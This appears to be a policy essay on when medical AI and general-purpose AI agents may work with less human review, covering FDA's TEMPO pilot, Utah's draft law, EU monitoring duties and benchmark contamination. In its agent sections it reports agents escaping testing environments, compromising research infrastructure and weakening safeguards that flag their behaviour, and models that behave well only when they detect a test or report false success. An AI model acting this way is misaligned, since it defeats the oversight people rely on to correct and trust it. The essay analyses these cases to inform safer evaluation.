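The second row assumes that auditors stop the software at the second error they find, which takes 20 days on average. If these are the only two possibilities, early release is worthwhile when the chance that the software is bad is below about 7%. The first 250 cases help estimate that chance, since software with a 1% error rate gets through them without an error only 8% of the time. At 1,000 renewals a day, with the same ten audits, the possible loss is ten times as large but the possible gain stays the same, so the chance of bad software has to be below 1%. A regulator who allows early release should therefore limit the number of patients until the audits have caught up.

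The totals also don't show who is harmed and who benefits. In the bad case, the ten extra errors all happen to patients in the first 20 days, while the maker avoids the cost of a long study and later patients get a better-tested system. People who join a clinical trial accept a similar burden for others, but they agree to it and an ethics board reviews the plan. Patients who receive a system after early release may not know that they are helping to test it.

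### TEMPO, a limited version of the trade

The FDA announced a pilot of this kind in *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025). Makers of devices for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic pain and depression can ask the agency not to enforce certain rules, including the requirement for authorisation before sale. In return, they collect data on their patients, share them with the FDA and later apply for authorisation. The FDA expects to select about ten makers in each of four clinical areas. The exemption covers only care under a new Medicare scheme that ties payment to measurable improvements in health, so a maker whose device doesn't work bears some of the cost.

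FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* admits only devices that do not pose a potential for serious risk and that patients use alongside clinician-supervised treatment. The pilot relaxes the evidence needed before sale but keeps clinician supervision, so good results would not by themselves justify removing that supervision.

Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, became the first participant in FDA's TEMPO pilot in July 2026. FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the selected devices are effective for the uses in the pilot. By 21 August three more companies had joined, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*. One of them, Limbic, offers Unpacked, an AI voice agent that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy to Medicare patients with significant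 depression or anxiety. Innolitics describes Unpacked as a generative AI device already on the market without FDA authorisation. Whether such a product is free of serious risk depends on how it responds when a patient talks about suicide, a rare event that early data may not contain.

ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO* notes that the FDA has not specified how much evidence a maker needs to enter TEMPO. The notice suggests data showing that the device is "adequately safe" and a reasonable expectation of benefit, with progress reports perhaps every six months. If software handles 100 cases a day, a rise in its error rate from 1% to 2% would add about 180 errors in six months, so the maker has to act on its own monitoring long before a report is due.

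The pilot may also show safety more clearly than benefit. People tend to join a blood-pressure programme when their readings are high, and some of those readings would have fallen anyway. The notice calls for performance goals and an analysis plan but doesn't require a comparison group, which would separate the device's effect from that natural fall.

The FDA may agree not to enforce the rules on informed consent and ethics boards, among others. Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2* reports that patients must still give enhanced consent and be told that the device is part of an FDA pilot. This partly answers the objection about early errors. The notice limits the number of manufacturers but not the number of patients each may treat.

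### The case against compulsory review

All these proposals treat human review as a protection that should be removed only once a system has qualified to work without it. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion piece in *JAMA*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) argue that review will soon make care worse in many cognitive tasks. Emanuel here disagrees with Wachter, his co-author on the licensing proposal, who believes that the best care will come from doctors aided by AI.

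The argument rests mainly on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments that combined people and AI. Working together improved results when people alone did better than the AI, but adding a person made the AI's results worse when the AI alone did better. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes two causes that Emanuel and colleagues suggest: experts often override advice even after hearing that it is more accurate than their own judgement, and doctors who rely on AI may lose the skill they need to check it.

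Emanuel and colleagues cite several comparisons to support their claim that AI is already ahead of doctors. OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 internists on 302 of those cases. In a small randomised trial of insulin dosing, patients using a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 days under standard care. They acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases and that a few recent studies still favour doctors. Two of the four authors have a stake in the outcome, since Neal Khosla runs the AI health company Curai Health and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

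The American Medical Association rejects the conclusion. Its chief executive told Axios (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop". Ranji objects more specifically that most of the cited studies measure steps such as reaching a diagnosis or following a guideline. Doing those steps better doesn't always make patients healthier, as the Kenyan trial showed.

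Accuracy can also be the wrong measure of what a reviewer adds. Suppose an AI is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, and a doctor who checks them all corrects 25 of its 50 errors but overturns 38 correct decisions. The doctor's review raises the total from 50 errors to 63, so the AI alone is more accurate. But if each corrected error would have done $50,000 of harm and each wrongly overturned decision costs $500 for a needless appointment, the review prevents $1.25 million of harm at a cost of $19,000.

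The argument does show that the previous section's formula should have included the harm reviewers cause in the cost of a review. If reviewers overturn 4% of correct renewals and each of those errors costs $500, a $20 review costs $40 in total, and the permitted error rate doubles from 0.08% to 0.16%. Emanuel and colleagues have therefore given a good reason to lower the evidence threshold for some tasks. Someone still has to show that a particular system meets that threshold with real patients in the place where it will be used.

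Other critics of human review want to strengthen something else instead. Law professor Nicholson Price argues that oversight relies too much on individual clinicians checking each recommendation, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), published in *The BMJ*, says that such checking moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. If an AI tool flags a nodule that the doctor believes is harmless, the doctor must either order a biopsy the patient may not need or take the blame if the tool was right.

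### Utah's draft law

Utah's draft of 24 November 2026 would still require meaningful review in most settings and would define the term. Nonalgorithmic describes three classes of system. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A directive system may act before a provider has looked at the case if it follows an approved protocol. An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without what the draft defines as meaningful review. In the second phase of the Doctronic pilot, physicians check renewals afterwards, so that phase would not count as assistive.

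The draft would allow directive and autonomous systems to operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, like the one that covers Doctronic. This is flexible, but officials would negotiate the amount of evidence with each company. The draft does make it harder to claim that a system is supervised when it hardly is. Such a safeguard would also help with the FDA's grid, where a maker could lower a product's rank by naming a supervisor who has no time to supervise.

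The draft is most detailed on liability. Whoever controls a system that acts before review would be liable for malpractice as a health care provider is, and a patient could recover the full amount from any one of the controllers. No agreement with the state could waive this liability. A company that might have to pay the real cost of an injury has a stronger reason to keep reviews than one whose liability is capped at $200. Bressman and colleagues would also divide liability by autonomy, with clinicians and institutions liable for closely supervised or high-risk functions and developers becoming liable as autonomy grows.

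A clinician who acts on a wrong output would be presumed to have met the standard of care if nothing about the system could reasonably have revealed the error. That seems fair, but it may add to the legal pressure clinicians already face to follow AI. In a study, 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When no AI was involved, 56.3% sided with the patient, compared with 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed. When readers learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, the share was 48.8%. Rejecting an AI's warning is thus legally risky, unless the jury hears how often the warnings are wrong. A reviewer who fears a lawsuit may defer to the software and so catch fewer errors.

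For every AI tool, hospitals would also have to record which version is running, which patients it is used on, who may overrule it and who is told about failures. Federal policy is moving in a different direction. From 28 December 2026, certified health record systems will no longer have to disclose how a predictive tool was built and how it performs, so Utah's hospitals would themselves have to get that information from the supplier. A draft bill by Senator Cassidy would have Medicare test paying for AI that performs a clinical function on its own.

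### Monitoring duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires monitoring of high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. Under Article 72, the provider must have a written monitoring plan and collect data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Article 26 requires hospitals and other users to monitor the system in operation and tell the provider about risks. These duties apply in addition to the assessment before sale, so monitoring doesn't replace earlier evidence.

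*Healthy AI*, the law firm Sheppard Mullin's review of 2025, gave 2 August 2026 as the general start date for the high-risk rules, with some deadlines extending to August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules, to August 2028 at the latest for AI in products such as medical devices.

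## Whether medicine's lessons carry over to general-purpose AI agents

Companies outside medicine face the same choice about human review as a clinic with prescription software. Many now use AI agents, systems built on a language model that carry out work in many steps with tools such as a code editor or a web browser. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude, the model made by the AI company Anthropic, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading meant completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The medical record suggests an argument about what such agents should have to show before they work with less supervision:

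1. Clinical prediction models often did worse outside the conditions in which developers built them.
2. The cause was a mismatch between test and use, which can occur in any field.
3. Developers also test AI agents in conditions unlike those of their use.
4. Tests in the setting of use, tests on later data and monitoring would expose the gap.

Therefore, an agent's autonomy should wait for such evidence.

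The conclusion also needs a fifth premise, that waiting does less harm than the errors it prevents. The threshold formula makes the same comparison. Suppose an agent edits a separate copy of a program, automated tests check the result, and an engineer can undo it with one command. Most errors then do little harm, and the company can reasonably learn by letting the agent work. So even if all four premises are true, the argument applies mainly to actions that can do serious harm or are hard to reverse, such as deleting customers' records.

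### Why clinical models failed

The first premise, that medical models often do worse in new settings, holds for the models that researchers have tested. The median AUC of 104 cardiovascular models fell on outside data, and the Epic sepsis model did far worse in Michigan than its developer had reported. But the 4C Mortality Score and Google's eye-screening system stayed accurate in new places, and nobody has tested most published models outside their original setting, so the evidence doesn't support a claim much stronger than "often".

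The second premise is only partly true. The mathematics of dataset shift is not specific to medicine, and Mukundan and colleagues give an example from hiring. An employer mainly sees the job performance of people it hired, so a model that does well on past employees may do badly on the kinds of applicant the employer used to reject. They also cite language tasks in which models scored well by picking up accidental patterns left by the people who labelled the data, much as X-ray networks picked up traces of the hospital.

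Clinical models also failed for reasons other than mismatch. In the COVID-19 review, small samples and poor statistics were more common faults than unrepresentative patients, and about a third of the cardiovascular models' drop in performance occurred because the outside patients were unusually similar to one another. Developers of large language models seldom have too little data overall. The failure rate of clinical models is therefore a poor guide to how often agents will fail. For agents as well as clinical models, though, a good result is evidence about conditions like those that produced it.

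### Benchmark contamination

Developers usually compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers were in a model's training data. The same fault occurs in medicine when a patient's records appear in both the training and the test set, but a hospital can search its own records for duplicates. Contamination is harder to check for in a language model because the training data are vast and usually secret.

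SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard benchmark for coding agents. It consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives a description of a bug and the unfixed code, and has to write a fix. Hidden tests then check whether it works. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

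OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for dropping the benchmark. One is that many of its tests reject correct answers. OpenAI had engineers audit 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned. Those 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark's 500, so an agent that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%. The best score had already reached 80.9%, so the benchmark could hardly distinguish a very good agent from a perfect one.

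The other reason is contamination. OpenAI had one of its models question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. Each of the three could reproduce the original correction or exact details of the description for some problems. Google's model did so for one problem when given only its identification number. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, which added six points to its score. One of them required a setting that the description did not mention, but GPT-5.2's written reasoning included information about the setting from the release notes for a later version of the software.

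OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which contamination was rarer. The best agents' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* because about 30% of the tasks were broken. An agent that passed only the sound tasks would score at most about 70%, so a score of 80.3% must include passes on broken tasks, some of which have tests that accept incomplete fixes.

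OpenAI traces many of these faults to the source of the tasks. Programmers wrote the tests for each task to check one particular code change, and the benchmark's makers reused them to define a correct solution. The tests are therefore a proxy label, like the billing codes that Epic's developers used to define sepsis. Adding more tasks of the same kind would not help.

### Time-split tests

A time-split test contains only questions written after a model's training data end, so the model can't have memorised the answers. Developers can compare the model's score on these questions with its score on older ones. Suppose a model's training data end in December, and it correctly answers 80% of questions from the previous autumn but only 60% of those from the following spring. The model may have memorised some of the autumn answers, or the spring questions may be harder.

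A second model whose data end in June can help separate these explanations, because both sets of questions are older than its cut-off. If it scores 85% on the autumn questions and 65% on the spring ones, the spring questions are probably harder. If it scores 85% on both, difficulty probably doesn't explain the first model's drop. Guo and colleagues made a similar comparison on hospital records by training a new model for each later year.

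Even then, memorised answers may not explain the whole drop, because the software the questions concern may have changed since December, which would be drift. How much each contributes matters less for a decision about autonomy than for research. The agent will work on tasks that arise after its training, so the 60% is the better guide to how it will do. Time-split tests also go out of date, since the next model's training data may include the questions, so someone has to keep writing new ones.

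The third premise is therefore true of many public benchmarks, but developers can also measure how agents do on their own staff's work.

### Uneven success across tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often coding agents completed the tasks that the company's researchers gave them. Such an estimate is much closer to local validation than a benchmark is. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that from 1 August to 18 October the agents succeeded without human help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

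Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, use "jaggedness" to describe this pattern, in which a model can match experts on hard tasks and fail at others that most people find simple. They want developers to measure and publish a profile of each model's strengths and weaknesses. An average would hide the pattern. If researchers gave the agents equal numbers of the two kinds of task, the average success rate would be 52%, which would not describe performance on either kind.

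A company should therefore grant autonomy task by task. In *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026) compare a clinical system's permitted uses to the measuring range of an instrument, outside which nobody should rely on its readings. Their system would first only flag problems, then make proposals for people to review, and finally act under supervision in a few clearly defined uses. Each step would require supporting evidence. An agent could be at the last step for one task and at the first for another.

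Whether to drop human checks on a task depends on the cost of a failure as well as the success rate. Suppose a check costs $100 and would catch half of the failures. With a failure rate of 21%, dropping the check makes sense only if a failure costs less than about $950. With a failure rate of 75%, the limit is about $270. These limits differ by a factor of less than four, but the cost of a failure may differ between tasks by a factor of thousands. A missed fault in a training run could waste weeks of computing, whereas code that doesn't work may fail its first automated test. The agents could therefore need more supervision on the task they do better.

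The 25% excludes tasks that succeeded after a person stepped in, so it also doesn't mean that three-quarters of the code was wrong. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), an earlier report from September, found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A decision about autonomy depends most on how many failures nobody would notice. An agent that stops and asks for help in 75 of 100 tasks may be safer to leave unsupervised than one that wrongly reports success in five.

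Researchers also choose what to delegate. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, but OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned. Suppose agents succeeded at 60% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones throughout. The overall rate would still rise from 23% to 46% if the share of easy tasks rose from 8% to 65%. A shift that large in seven months is unlikely, so the agents probably did improve, but the example shows that the success rate depends on which tasks people delegate. If a company began automatically sending every task of some kind to an agent, the agent would receive the tasks that people had been keeping for themselves, and its earlier success rate would no longer apply.

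The September report used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 40 of 100 tasks succeeded, 30 failed and 30 were uncertain, this method would give a success rate of 57%, although the true rate could be from 40% to 70%. An agent's mistakes may be hardest to see in the uncertain cases, so a test for autonomy should have people examine at least a sample of them.

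Even "monitoring training runs" may be too broad a category, as some of Utah's classes of medicines were. Using narrower categories takes more data overall, because each one needs its own sample. Estimating a success rate of about 79% to within five percentage points takes about 255 tasks of each kind. With 50 tasks of each kind, the margin of error is 11 points.

### Whether tests in use would expose the gap

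The fourth premise has good support in medicine, where local validation in Michigan exposed the weakness of the Epic model and later data exposed the drift of EuroSCORE. Experience with agents also supports it. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, behaviour that a coding score would not have revealed. OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that provides isolated training environments and restored it with tighter restrictions.

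Silent deployment is harder with agents, though. A sepsis model can run unseen on every patient because a hidden prediction doesn't affect care. An agent's second step depends on the result of its first, so it can't be tested without letting it act. A company can have the agent prepare a complete change to a program and wait for approval, but this doesn't work for a negotiation or a conversation with a customer. The company can also test the agent in a sandbox, which is a copy of the real system, but the sandbox lacks real customers and colleagues, and the agent may escape it. EconoTimes reports that California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which, according to the state, its agents escaped testing environments. Developers therefore need far more evidence of safety before testing an agent than before silently testing a prediction model. Drug companies similarly need some evidence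 of safety before they first give a drug to people.

An agent with access to a company's software may also be able to tamper with its own monitoring, whereas a sepsis model can't edit the control chart that tracks its errors. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. The fourth premise holds for agents only if they can't change the monitoring system, its records or the rules for stopping them.

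### Differences that loosen the lesson

Language models learn from text that covers many fields, places and periods, while many clinical models learn from one health system. An agent is therefore less likely to meet a situation entirely unlike its training data, and a company may need to test it in fewer places. However, broader training data are more likely to contain the questions used to test the agent, and a company that buys an agent usually can't find out which kinds of task the data under-represent.

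General-purpose models are also improving quickly. METR, an independent AI evaluator, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Rundown AI. Last year's test is therefore more likely to understate than overstate what a current model can do, whereas an old test of a frozen clinical model usually risks overstating it. Rapid improvement weakens the case for delaying autonomy because of an old failure, but the company still has to retest, since a new version can be better on average and worse at one task.

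AI agents are replaced too quickly for some kinds of study. A trial as long as MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial, would describe agents that nobody still used. But agents produce results much faster than clinics do. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's agents did an average of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day. An organisation that ran 1,000 agent tasks a day would reach the 3,750 cases in the blood-pressure example in four days.

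Checking those cases would take longer. Ten people would need about eight working days if each check took ten minutes, which is short enough to repeat for each major version, but over four months if each check took two hours. A company can reduce the delay by writing the test and its pass mark once and rerunning the test after every change, including vendor updates. Because models are replaced quickly, companies have a good reason to use shorter tests but only a weak one to accept a higher error rate.

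### Differences that tighten it

Many of an agent's tasks have no single outcome that defines success. Once a hospital has chosen a definition of sepsis, each patient either meets it or doesn't, even though doctors disagree about how to define it. Research tasks have no such definition of success, and even programming tasks are hard to grade. When OpenAI audited the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, its AI-assisted review counted 200 broken tasks and its engineers counted 249.

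An agent can also do damage while completing its task, for example by deleting a file that someone else needs. The task would still count towards the agent's success rate. An evidence threshold for agents therefore needs a separate limit on harmful side effects, and someone has to check for them. It isn't possible to list every side effect, so a clean record is evidence only about the kinds of damage that reviewers looked for.

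AI models may also behave differently in tests than in real use. A sepsis formula gives the same risk estimate for the same findings in a study and on a ward, but a language model responds to everything in its input, including signs that a task is artificial, such as invented names or an unusually tidy set of files. If training rewards good behaviour in tests, a model may learn to behave well mainly when a task looks like a test.

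Suppose an agent breaks a serious rule in 1% of real tasks but never in a task it identifies as a test, and it identifies 80% of tests. Testers would see violations in only 0.2% of cases. Ordinary software with a 1% error rate has an 8% chance of completing 250 test cases without an error, but this agent would have a 61% chance. More tests of the same kind would only estimate the 0.2% rate more precisely, not the 1% rate in real tasks. The best remedy is to audit real tasks, chosen at random after the agent has finished them. Evidence from actual use is therefore more important for agents than for prediction models, and it has to come from supervised work because the agent hasn't yet justified more autonomy.

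### What AI developers require before wider use

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, use by the company's own staff and release to outsiders, and requires a review before a model moves to the next stage. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes the controls on the first stage. Models train without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet. Staff can also halt the output of any research job within 35 seconds of an order.

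OpenAI also wants structured safety documents before it continues training any of its most advanced models with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally, each document would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this an aspiration, because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft. Mukundan and colleagues propose a similar document, a Validity Case, for systems that make claims about people. It would state the claim, the evidence, the permitted uses, and what follows if the evidence fails, from narrower use to reconsidering decisions already made.

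The table compares the main requirements with their medical counterparts.

| Requirement for AI models | Nearest medical counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Offline training and a rapid halt | None for prediction models | An agent can do harm before anyone puts it to use |
| Monitored use by staff | A supervised pilot at one hospital | The first users are AI experts, unlike most later users |
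| Review before each stage | FDA authorisation | The company reviews its own model |
| Safety case | The evidence in an application to the FDA | It also has to cover what the model might do against instructions |
| Capability threshold | None | A better test result leads to stricter controls |
| Assessment by METR | External validation by independent researchers | METR measured the pace of progress, and Anthropic could withhold evidence |
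| Disclosure of incidents | Reports of adverse events | The harm may be to computer systems, with no patient to report it |

Capability thresholds have no medical counterpart because a sepsis model doesn't become more dangerous when it ranks patients better. An agent that gets better at finding weaknesses in software can help attackers as well as defenders. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rules out releasing a model with a "High" capability until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a "Critical" capability requires safeguards during development too. In August 2026, after preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have reached the critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI restricted work on the model to more secure environments. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also describes closer monitoring of models' written reasoning. A company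 that wants to avoid such restrictions has an incentive to find a low score, so evaluators need to look for the best a model can do. When they test whether a model is ready for autonomy, they need to look for its failures.

These gates sometimes stop a model. OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. But OpenAI makes that decision itself, whereas the maker of an autonomous eye-screening device needs the FDA's agreement. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them.

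Restricting one model may also do less than it appears to. OpenAI reports that computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the week after the August restrictions, but increased work on other models offset about 85% of that fall. A threshold meant to control a kind of task, such as unsupervised changes to security software, has to apply to every model that might take over the task.

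AI companies' internal use of agents needs particular attention because it begins before public release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk assessment to released models, but to internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight. By contrast, a hospital that tested software on its own patients could not treat the testing as a private matter.

Outside assessment is the closest parallel to external validation. METR's staff had deep access to Anthropic, whose safety policy sets a threshold for AI progress that AI itself has sped up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 spans two, so whether Anthropic meets the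 threshold depends on which figure is used, as it did with IDx-DR's sensitivity. Using the upper end is safer for a threshold that triggers precautions.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold. She also quoted a securities filing from earlier that week, in which Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a wider interval of about 1.3 to 3 for capabilities in general. The assessment was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion. Fast progress also doesn't show that Claude needs less supervision on any particular task.

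Researchers have begun to score AI developers' safety policies much as they score medical papers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Like a TRIPOD score, such an assessment rates a document, so it can show what a company has committed to but not whether its models are safe.

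None of the requirements in the table amounts to a randomised trial, although many agents' tasks would suit one. A company could randomly assign tasks to an agent working alone or to the same agent with a human reviewer. Assessors who don't know which tasks were reviewed would then check the results for serious faults. If review reduces such faults from 1.5% of tasks to 1%, a trial would need about 7,700 tasks in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 1,000 tasks a day, the agents would finish them in about 16 days.
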